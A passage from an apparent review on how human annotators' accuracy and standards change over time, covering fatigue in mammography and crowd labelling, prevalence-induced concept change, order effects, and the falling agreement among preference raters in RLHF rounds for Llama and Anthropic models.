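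A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by 5 per cent over the first 100 women in a session, while false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The fall in detected cancers is close to the 4 per cent decline found by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, although they present their result as partly in contrast with the Norwegian one. Both studies may have found the same small effect, which was statistically significant only in the Norwegian study. The English team recommends letting readers examine up to 200 women in a row if they wish. This would reduce unnecessary recalls, but the evidence doesn't rule out more missed cancers.

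After a break of at least 20 minutes, readers became less selective again and false alarms returned. After at least eight hours, readers started at a recall rate of about 5 per cent. A temporary change in the reader's threshold explains this better than exhaustion does. By the definitions used so far, this change is a short-lived form of drift that resets with a break, so recovery after rest does not by itself prove fatigue.

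The falling recall rate also resembles decision fatigue, the proposed tendency to choose the easiest or default option after making many decisions. For these readers, the default is not to recall the woman. But choosing the default more often doesn't mean deciding worse, and the follow-up tests suggest that most of the avoided recalls would have been mistakes. When health records contain only the decisions, such as whether a doctor ordered a test, researchers can't tell from them whether the doctor was tired or had become more selective for good reason.

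### Radiologists at different times of day

Comparisons by time of day suggest larger changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop at which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83 per cent in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. In the English programme, by contrast, specificity rose during a session. Doctors can behave differently at a workshop, where no patient depends on their answer, and time of day is an imperfect measure of fatigue because a radiologist reading in the late morning may have only just started.

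Mou and colleagues also describe a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each draft with the final version after a senior colleague's review. The two versions tended to become less similar over the working day. Similarity partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. This pattern fits fatigue quite well, but similarity measures changes in wording, and a complicated case may need more rewriting however alert the trainee was. If more complicated cases arrived in the afternoon, the comparison would again mix the effects of difficulty and time.

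The changes may also have been small. Mou and colleagues used the pattern to simulate a radiologist whose accuracy varied over the week, and had to exaggerate the pattern before it changed which cases a model should pass to the human.

### Nine million annotations

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed crowd workers who produced about nine million image annotations over periods of up to nine months. Some described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about one, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The accuracy analysis covers people who completed at least 100 tasks of one type, with several annotations per task.

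| | Descriptions | Questions and answers | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with at least 100 tasks | 657 | 128 | 177 |
| As a share of all workers | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| Accuracy at the start | 97.9% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy at the end | 96.6% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

No average changed by more than 1.3 points, and verification improved slightly. Workers also cut their verification time by about 25 per cent, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item.

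Hata and colleagues had no answer key and relied on the majority vote of three workers, which could hide a change that all the workers shared. To check for this, they had new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months later. The majority decision was the same for 99.3 per cent of the items, so a large shared change is unlikely.

The descriptions could easily score well on accuracy, because a worker can keep writing "the sky is blue" and be right nearly every time. The share of distinct two-word sequences in people's descriptions fell from 82 to 78 per cent, and about 7 per cent of the long-term workers wrote very repetitive descriptions that would suit almost any image. A model would learn less from these workers' descriptions, even though they were accurate.

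Hata and colleagues tested for lasting decline, but fatigue is temporary. They ordered each worker's tasks from first to last and compared the earliest with the latest. A worker who got worse every evening and recovered by morning would have shown no decline over the months. To detect that pattern, researchers would have to order the tasks from the start of each sitting, as the 2024 mammography analysis did.

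### Two hundred images in one session

Researchers can use the CIFAR-10H data set to measure how accuracy changes within a single session. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck", with an average accuracy of 94.9 per cent. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks, which were extra images meant to catch careless workers.

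Some drops of more than 10 points would occur by chance. If every annotator had a constant accuracy of 95 per cent, the difference between two sets of 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. About one person in 2,400 would then show a drop that large, which is about one person in this data set. Less accurate annotators have more variable scores. If one annotator in twenty were only 80 per cent accurate, that group alone would have about four such drops. Chance could therefore explain several of the 18 cases, but probably not all.

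A few individual records show clear drops in accuracy. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15 per cent accuracy for a short stretch, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, and then recovered fully. Other annotators stayed accurate on the same images, so the images weren't unusually hard. The drops were so sudden that these two annotators seem more likely to have stopped paying attention than to have slowly tired.

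Mou and colleagues counted the people who got worse but not those who got better, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to fatigue. If 18 people had also improved by more than 10 points, large changes would be equally common in both directions and would not be evidence of fatigue in particular. If only one or two had improved that much, a real decline in a small group would be the better explanation.

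Either way, the effect on the whole data set is tiny, because these eighteen people are 0.7 per cent of the annotators. Even if each person's accuracy fell by 30 points, average accuracy in the second half would drop by 0.2 points. The effect would be larger in a project with ten annotators, where one person like this would make a tenth of the labels less reliable.

### The same 80 images in random order

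*Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data* (Zhou, Siegel and colleagues, 2018) reports the cleanest test of fatigue on a labelling task. Participants drew boxes around maize tassels in the same 80 photographs. Each person saw the photographs in a different random order, so late images were on average as hard as early ones. Each image was scored from 0 to 100 for how well the participant's boxes matched an expert's.

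All three groups got slightly worse as they went along. Zhou and colleagues give the decline per image and call it almost negligible for paid workers and only slightly more noticeable for students. Multiplying by the length of the task gives a different impression of the students:

| | Experienced paid workers ("Masters") | Other paid workers | Students earning course credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score per image | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.095 |
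| Fall from first image to last | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Typical time per image | 30 seconds | 29 seconds | 17 seconds |

A loss of 7.5 points in under half an hour is not negligible. The students worked almost twice as fast as the paid workers, and all three groups spent less than half as long on the last image as on the first. Since the students spent the least time on the task but declined the most, low motivation is a more likely cause than tiredness. A simple model trained on the students' boxes did about as well as one trained on the paid workers', so the lower scores had little practical effect.

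### The people who stop

Zhou and colleagues analysed only people who finished all 80 images, which excluded 35 of the 161 they recruited. If the people who gave up were the ones who were tiring, the true decline was steeper than the table shows.

Dropout can hide fatigue even when researchers keep all the data. Suppose 100 annotators start at 95 per cent accuracy, and 30 of them tire and fall to 80 per cent. Average accuracy drops to 90.5 per cent. If those 30 then leave, the average returns to 95 per cent, and a chart of weekly accuracy shows a dip and a recovery even though no annotator improved.

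In a separate experiment with 1,134 people, Hata and colleagues saw how readily workers leave. They checked the workers' accuracy with questions whose answers they already knew, and set the pass mark at either 96 or 70 per cent. Some workers could see the pass mark and their rating, while others learned only whether their work had been accepted. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 per cent in all four groups. But of the 267 workers who could see the 96 per cent pass mark, 200 stopped once they fell below it. When the visible pass mark was 70 per cent, almost everybody who fell below it continued.

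Many of the workers who left may have been unlucky rather than bad or tired, and decided not to risk having their work rejected. The rating covered the last 30 check questions, so a pass mark of 96 per cent allowed only one mistake. Someone with a steady accuracy of 94 per cent would make two or more mistakes in 30 questions more than half the time.

The long-term records account for dropout better than a weekly chart would. Hata and colleagues compared the start and end of each person's own work, so anyone whose work got worse before they left should have lowered the final figure. The records still exclude workers who left before completing 100 tasks, at least three quarters of the workforce for every type of task. They also miss anyone who stopped at the first sign of tiredness. Stopping that early protects the quality of the data but makes the task look less tiring than it is.

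When less accurate labellers drop out, the resulting rise in average accuracy can also look like learning. Brenskelle, Guralnick and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, had online volunteers look for leaves, flowers and fruits in photographs of pressed plants. Volunteers who labelled a single image were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for those who labelled more than 100. Practice could explain the difference, but more accurate volunteers may also be more likely to carry on.

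Comparing the regulars' first few images with their later ones would distinguish between the two explanations. Hata and colleagues made a similar comparison for workers who wrote questions and answers. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points on average. At least in that project, most of the differences in accuracy between long-term workers existed almost from the start.

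### Why the experiments and the records disagree

Laboratory vigilance tasks are designed to be hard to sustain. The signals are rare and brief, and the experimenter sets the pace, so a participant who lapses for two seconds can miss one. An email or an X-ray stays on the screen until someone decides, so an annotator whose mind wanders can look again, and the lapse makes the work slower instead of less accurate. This protection disappears if the annotator clicks through without looking, as some CIFAR-10H workers seem to have done.

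Workers can also usually choose when to rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport baggage screeners in which one group worked for the usual 20 minutes and another for up to an hour, with breaks whenever they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of the simulated weapons and other threats that the researchers had added to the images. Data from workers who can stop when they are tired don't show how well they would work if a project required them to finish a batch by the end of the day.

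Greater reluctance to label items positive can raise accuracy when positives are rare, as in mammography, but lower it when they are common, as in the ten-round email study. An active-learning project therefore can't use the mammography results to predict whether its annotators will become more or less accurate, although the results suggest that people's thresholds can move within half an hour.

### Tired annotators and harder items

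None of these records contains a planned rise in difficulty, so none of them tests the situation that active learning can create. A full comparison needs both easy and hard items early in the project and both again late, but uncertainty sampling tends to supply only easy items early and hard items late. The replayed crowd labels show the effect of difficulty averaged over time, and the mammography trial shows the effect of time averaged over difficulty. Adding the two effects correctly predicts accuracy on hard items late in the project only if fatigue lowers accuracy as much on hard items as on easy ones.

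It probably doesn't. In the response model used for exams, with two possible labels, the same loss of ability (half a unit here) has very different effects depending on the items:

| | Very easy items | Easy items | Hard items | Very hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when rested | 98% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy when tired | 97% | 85% | 69% | 57% |

Tiredness lowers accuracy by about one point on the very easy items and six on the hard ones. The image descriptions and the CIFAR-10H photographs were mostly very easy, with accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent. Their stable results are good evidence that most workers kept paying attention, but weak evidence that they would have coped as well with difficult items at the end of a session. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on the difficulty of the case, but they leave this effect out of their simulated experts.

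Experiments that varied the demands of the work have given mixed results. Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which people watched for particular pairs of digits. With a simple rule, they detected fewer pairs as time went on, but with a more complicated rule they detected more, perhaps because the task held their attention. Later experiments did not reproduce the improvement. Among 22 baggage screeners, by contrast, performance declined over time mainly when the images came quickly. Difficulty may therefore worsen fatigue in some tasks and prevent boredom in others. In all these experiments the demands stayed constant within a session, whereas an annotator in active learning may face harder items as the work goes on.

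Testing whether fatigue lowers accuracy more on hard items than on easy ones means comparing two differences, each of which is uncertain. This takes about four times as many labels as measuring a fatigue effect of the same size. To detect a 10-point gap between the two differences at accuracies near 55 per cent, a project would need roughly 3,100 labels, spread evenly over easy and hard items and over early and late parts of the session.

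## When annotators' standards change

The mammography readers became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on, and a break reversed this. Other changes in standards last longer and have nothing to do with tiredness. Researchers can detect them by asking people to label the same items again, or by changing the mix of items while keeping session length the same.

### The same items two weeks later

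In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to label 50 items from each of four language tasks, then to label the same items again two weeks later. The workers judged whether a text was offensive; whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether an expression referred to anything. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds of every task.

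| Share of matching labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (2 labels) | 74% | 68% |
| Sentiment (3 labels) | 69% | 64% |
| Entailment (3 labels) | 73% | 59% |
| Reference (2 labels) | 81% | 76% |
| All four tasks | 74% | 67% |

People changed about 26 per cent of their labels, so they disagreed with themselves almost as often as with each other (33 per cent). Even the most consistent person changed more than 18 per cent, so a few careless workers can't account for this. For offensive language, the result is what one would expect if annotators were sure of half the texts and tossed a coin for the rest.

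The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figures probably overstate how often people change their minds about ordinary items. The figures may be more accurate for the harder queries in the late rounds of active learning.

To test whether ambiguous items were more likely to change labels, two language researchers sorted the items into "ambiguous", "subjective" and "straightforward". These categories did not explain which labels changed (p = 0.26), but the test was weak. The researchers barely agreed on the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and a set of items chosen for disagreement contains few that are truly straightforward. Ambiguity may still matter, but the researchers could not reliably recognise it by reading the items.

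Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the gap between an annotator's first and repeat labels, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew. Their standards may have changed more over the longer gaps, or they may have forgotten their first answers. Most researchers who report intra-annotator agreement repeat items within a single session, when annotators can often remember their first answers.

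Annotators can label very consistently over time when clear rules determine the answer. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes its author's grammatical annotation of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. When identical phrases came up again weeks or months later, over 99 per cent of the part-of-speech labels matched. The paper treats this as an upper limit, since repeated formulas are the easiest text to label consistently.

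### Three ways to change 24 labels

The share of labels that changed does not show why they changed. Suppose an annotator labels 100 messages in round one, calls 30 of them abusive, and labels the same messages again in round eight. In each column below, 24 labels change:

| | Random change of mind | Lower threshold | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "abusive" to "not abusive" | 12 | 2 | 2 |
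| From "not abusive" to "abusive" | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Called abusive in round eight | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Which messages change | Borderline ones, in both directions | Mostly mild insults just below the old threshold | Mostly messages that publish someone's home address |

The annotator who changes their mind at random has the same standard as before but applies it unreliably to close cases. An annotator with a stable standard should make about as many changes in each direction, even if one label is much rarer. This holds only if the project repeats items regardless of their first label. If it rechecks only the "abusive" ones, every change will be towards "not abusive". A split as uneven as 22 to 2 would arise by chance only about once in 28,000 attempts, so the other two annotators' standards have almost certainly changed.

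The annotator with the lower threshold now needs less convincing to call a mild insult abusive, but has no new reason for doing so. The annotator who revises the rule has read several messages in later rounds that gave out a person's address, realised that these were threats, and now labels all such messages as abusive. The counts in the two columns are identical, so project staff have to read the messages and ask the annotator for the reason.

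Real projects often have too few repeats for this. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the "rather than" style of phrasing in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those its two annotators labelled. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random change. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, but two changes would go the same way half the time by chance. At least six changes, all in one direction, are needed for statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

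The second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels is more suggestive. It rose from 5.6 per cent in the first batch to 10.0 per cent in the second, counting only items from 2026, and stayed flat within each batch. Gradual tiring would not produce a jump like that. The annotator may have come back on a different day with a different threshold, or been influenced by the results of the first batch, which the team had analysed before the second began. Because the items came in random order, a changing threshold would affect all types of item about equally, and comparisons between types would remain fairly safe. Active learning lacks this protection when the hard items come last, because the threshold may then differ between easy and hard items.

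Changes can also be systematic without making any label more common. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the text in mostly the same places each time but gave the segments different labels from a list of seven. The sequence of labels was similar in both readings, but each label started a step earlier or later. Counting how often each label occurred would have missed this change, though a study of one reader is only an illustration.

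### When blue dots become rare

The best evidence that rested, attentive people's standards can drift comes from psychology. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue end of the range, while for the other that share fell in steps from 50 per cent in the first 200 trials to 6 per cent from trial 351 onwards.

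By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements hardly changed. Both groups did the same number of trials and could take a break after every 50, so neither tiredness nor practice can explain the difference. The change affected dots in the middle of the range, and people judged the clearest cases as before.

Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the shift in several ways:

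- They told people in advance that blue dots would become less common.
- They asked people to judge a colour the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of them the chance of a $10 bonus for being consistent.
- They reduced the share of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually.

People widened the category every time. By the study's main statistical measure, people with a chance of a bonus shifted less than those given no special instructions, but people who were only asked to be consistent did not shift less. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent, people narrowed the category instead.

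Judgements that require reading shifted too. In another of the seven experiments, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, with no time limit. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to 4 per cent, students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier.

These experiments contradict an older finding that screeners miss more guns and knives in simulated baggage scans, and flag fewer ambiguous objects, when those weapons are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) says people also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that the results differed because some people were told whether their answers were right and others weren't. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*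 (2021), they tested 51 people online, each with and without this feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent. People widened their category of blue without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions, and only the threshold for saying "yes" moved. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people again narrowed the category with feedback, but without feedback they widened it only if they had not already done the task with feedback.

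The effect on accuracy depends on how common each class is, as it did for the annotator who grew more cautious about flagging emails. When abusive messages are rare, widening the category tends to lower accuracy, because most of the additional messages flagged are harmless.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In March 2026, a researcher wrote on a replication site run by FORRT, a group that promotes open research, that he had reproduced the results of the first dot experiment from the original data. He added that a student he supervised had failed to replicate them with new participants online, and that he was looking for partners to try again. Lyu and colleagues did find the effect online, so running the experiment online doesn't by itself explain the failure. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* points to other findings that suggest the effect depends on social context.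 The shift seems real in at least some settings, but nobody can yet predict its size for a particular labelling task.

### When the model changes the mix

Active learning routinely changes the mix of items, and can make a category more or less common. If 5 per cent of the messages in a pool are abusive, a random first batch of 100 will contain about five. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about half of the messages that uncertainty sampling then selects will be abusive. The experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests that annotators would then start to call fewer borderline messages abusive. Always selecting the messages that the model rates most likely to be abusive could have the opposite effect, because it gradually uses up the abusive messages in the pool.

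A shift would also do more damage in active learning than in an ordinary project. The dot experiments changed people's judgements of borderline cases, which are the cases uncertainty sampling selects. Suppose a new threshold changes the label on a quarter of borderline messages and on none of the clear ones. Two or three labels would change in a batch of 100 with 10 borderline messages, compared with 20 in a batch with 80 borderline messages. The model would then learn a boundary that fits the new threshold and select its next queries around that boundary.

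Annotators rarely learn whether their labels were right, so their situation usually resembles the experiments without feedback. However, none of the experiments let a model choose the items. The experiments changed how often people saw clear examples of each class, whereas uncertainty sampling may remove the clear examples of both classes.

### The influence of the previous item

The order of items can change their labels even when the mix of items stays the same. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether workers' labels depended on their previous label, after allowing for the correct answer. When workers judged which of two events happened first, the more accurate ones tended to alternate between the two answers. For a worker who would otherwise have been equally likely to give either answer, the chance of repeating the previous one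 fell to about 36 per cent. Workers may expect the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

Scores for machine translations moved the other way. Workers scored a sentence 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Among reliable workers, the influence of the previous score shrank by about two thirds between the first and last parts of a 100-sentence batch. This looks more like people learning to use the scale than fatigue, which would be expected to make them more careless.

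Annotators may notice these effects themselves. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Here the score moved away from those of the preceding texts, whereas the translation scores moved towards the previous one. A project therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the bias is always in the same direction.

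An annotator's first round may be a poor baseline for measuring drift, because the scores may spread out afterwards even if the items and the annotator's opinion of them stay the same. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers each scored five items, and the researchers used all 120 possible orders. Scores for different items were closer together at the start. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. The paper suggests that people avoid extreme scores until they know the range.

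Giving each annotator a different random order turns the influence of neighbouring items into noise, which mostly averages out. If everyone sees the same order, much of the influence remains after averaging. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers who had rated the translations in the same order, the gap shrank only from 0.18 to 0.12. Shuffling doesn't correct for a change in the mix of items between rounds, because every annotator still gets the new mix.

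### Revising the rules while grading

Some changes of standard are improvements. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade the output of a language model that picked out the names mentioned in tweets. They used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks and compared the checks with their own "good" and "bad" grades. None of them graded for more than about ten minutes at a stretch, so fatigue is unlikely to explain any change in their standards.

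Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

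The term covers some changes that are much better justified than others. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes gave the plain name "Nike", and began to wonder whether the plain name should be acceptable. The original criterion did not address this case, so revising it to do so would be justified. Two others at first rejected any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was too strict for the purpose, or lowered their standards to match what the model could do.

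One way to check whether a newer rule is an improvement is to write down both versions and ask someone who doesn't know which came first to choose between them. If annotators prefer the newer rule only because the model keeps breaking the older one, an outsider has no reason to prefer it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more practice would settle people's criteria, since the participants were adapting to the particular outputs they saw. A new version of the model would make different mistakes and could prompt further revisions. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it did not measure whether the revised grades were more accurate.

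A project can also suppress useful revisions by rewarding consistency. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a "bad" grade to an output they thought was acceptable, just to match their earlier grades. Grading this way raises intra-annotator agreement by adding labels the annotator believes are wrong. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) points out that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence.

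In that study, people identified techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation task. Their labels changed a lot (an average alpha of 0.44 between each person's two sets), but agreement between people barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. If everyone had been learning the same better standard, their labels should have converged. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, so the study is at most weak evidence that the changes were improvements.

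### Why agreement misses a shared shift

As with the two reviewers of the job-interview system, comparing annotators with each other can't reveal a shift they all share. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 messages in round one and round eight, and 20 of the messages are mild insults. In round one both call all the insults acceptable, and in round eight both call them abusive. They disagree on the same 8 other messages each time:

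| | Round one | Round eight |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "abusive" | 26 | 46 |
| Both choose "not abusive" | 66 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Agreement is the same even though a fifth of the labels have changed, and kappa has risen slightly because the labels are now more evenly split. The falling agreement among the email analysts has the same limitation, as it can show that they moved apart but not how far they all shifted in the same direction.

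Abercrombie and colleagues expected annotators to agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels only in a few situations, such as mass spamming or a change in society's values like the one that followed the #MeToo movement. Active learning could be a more ordinary cause, because it changes the mix of items for all annotators at once. Raters who compare the answers of successive language models could also change their standards together.

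### Better labels that don't match the old ones

Even a justified change in standards leaves contradictory labels in the training set. Suppose a project labels messages over eight rounds, and five messages in each round publish someone's address. If the annotators label these messages "not abusive" for four rounds and then decide they are abusive, the training set will contain 20 with each label. The later labels are better, but the model may do worse on such messages than if the annotators had kept the old rule.

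The revision also distorts the accuracy figures, because the same labels score differently depending on which rule the experts used to write the answer key. If they used the old rule, the annotators lose 4 percentage points in the last four rounds (20 labels out of 500). If they used the new rule, the annotators lose those points in the first four rounds instead, and seem to improve.

Relabelling the early messages would remove the contradiction, and only 20 of the 500 need to change. But to find those 20, the annotators have to reread all the early messages they labelled "not abusive", and they may judge them by a threshold that has since moved for other reasons.

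## Preference ratings as language models improve

In successive rounds of preference ratings, people compare answers from newer versions of the model. If those answers are more alike than before, raters will agree less often even when their way of working hasn't changed. Tiredness and changing standards can also lower agreement, and most published figures don't separate these causes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

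The formula that turns reward scores into preferences, 1 / (1 + e^−gap), is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. If training raised every answer's score by five points, the probabilities would stay the same. If it narrowed the gaps, agreement would fall:

| Gap between the scores | Chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer | Chance that two raters make the same choice |
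|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% |

At a gap of 0.2, two raters agree barely more than half the time. The middle column also gives the highest accuracy any reward model could reach, because even a model given the exact gap could only predict the more likely choice. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall even if neither the raters nor the model got worse.

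A tired rater could produce the same figures. Suppose tiredness halves a rater's sensitivity, so that a gap of 2 between scores affects their choice only as much as a gap of 1 used to. They would pick the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, as a rested rater would if the gap were 1. More ratings of the same kind can't distinguish a tired rater from a smaller gap, just as exam results alone can't distinguish weaker students from harder questions.

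A preference rate of 55 per cent is ambiguous in another way. Every rater might be nearly indifferent, or 55 per cent of them might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because indifferent raters would repeat their choice only about half the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 74 per cent of the pairs they had first called "much" better and 59 per cent of those they had called "slightly" better. The difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance.

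### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a now outdated family of models, records successive rounds of preference rating in unusual detail. Raters wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and chose one. They also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000.

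Over the batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributes this to improvements in its models, which meant raters often had to choose between two equally good answers.

This is plausible, but the work also changed in other ways. Meta kept adding raters and asked them to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. The average comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or parts of words), which could lead raters to skim. Harder prompts can also make answers difficult to choose between because both are poor. Reward scores declined over successive batches of prompts, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder.

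The reward model for helpfulness predicted the raters' choices much better when they had a strong preference. The last column shows the score gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same percentage:

| Rater's verdict on the chosen answer | Reward model's accuracy | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 |
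| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 |

A change in the mix of ratings can lower the reward model's average accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same. If the four ratings made up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of an early batch, the model would be right about 70 per cent of the time. If the shares were reversed in a late batch, the model would be right about 62 per cent of the time.

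Breaking down accuracy by batch as well as by rating would help explain the trend. If the answers had become more alike and raters used the scale as before, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs should have stayed about the same. If raters had become more reluctant to use that rating, only the clearest pairs would still have received it, and accuracy should have risen. Careless rating would have lowered accuracy. The check is imperfect because, as Meta notes, a reward model can quickly become less accurate on a newer model's answers.

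The ratings also entered the training itself. Meta's loss function required a larger score gap for pairs with a stronger preference:

loss = −log P, with P calculated from (score of chosen − score of rejected − margin)

When the loss used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, the reward model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, while its average accuracy rose only from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent. Because the margins depend on the ratings, a change in how raters use the scale alters the reward model even if they still choose the same answers.

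### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar loop at Anthropic. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. The earliest comparisons came from a single model. For the next set, the system usually generated 16 candidate answers and used an earlier reward model to select the best. The last set came from newly trained models, which the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

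| | Original model | Selected answers | Weekly updated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 44,000 | 52,000 | 22,000 |
| Final reward model's accuracy | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| Equivalent gap | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Anthropic concludes that better answers are harder to tell apart. The decline is too large to be due to chance if the team held out about one comparison in twenty for testing, as it did for the earlier data. The true decline in the gap may have been larger, because the team had already dropped every comparison that a rater marked with the weakest preference.

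These accuracies depend on the reward model as well as the raters. Accuracy was again lower when the team looked only at pairs in which both answers scored highly, and the team gave three possible reasons. One is the Bradley–Terry effect, since two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The other two are that telling sophisticated answers apart may take more skill and that the training data contained few such answers.

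Anthropic thinks its raters probably improved during the project, which would have hidden part of any decline. The raters' standards may also have risen across the whole group. In one comparison, the models' ratings were closer together than in an earlier experiment. Anthropic attributes this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but adds that the raters had grown used to better models by then.

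Anthropic found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the Bradley–Terry formula closely predicted how often raters chose the higher-scored response at each score gap. This supports the formula but doesn't rule out tired raters, because training fits the scores to whatever choices people make. If all the raters became half as sensitive, a new reward model would learn gaps half as wide and could fit the curve just as well.

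Low agreement doesn't prove careless work either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63 per cent of some 320 comparisons, and called this poor. The formula gives the same agreement rate for careful people judging answers 1.1 points apart.

### Later disclosures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference ratings. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target its weaknesses, so prompt difficulty and model quality again rose together. Meta trained only on pairs in which the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. This removes many near-random labels from training, but researchers who want to know how their raters are changing should keep the discarded pairs for analysis.

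More recent papers give less detail about human raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their training data, describes how Meta used its Llama 2 preference ratings and finds no related information in follow-up work, although the Llama 3 paper does say which ratings Meta kept. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models to label preference pairs for its reward models, giving them nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and up to eight examples of labelled pairs. Language models don't get tired, but their labels can't show how people's ratings change as the answers improve.

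### Training on difficult pairs

If late rounds produce many close pairs, developers must decide whether to train on them. Recent experiments mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as an implicit reward.

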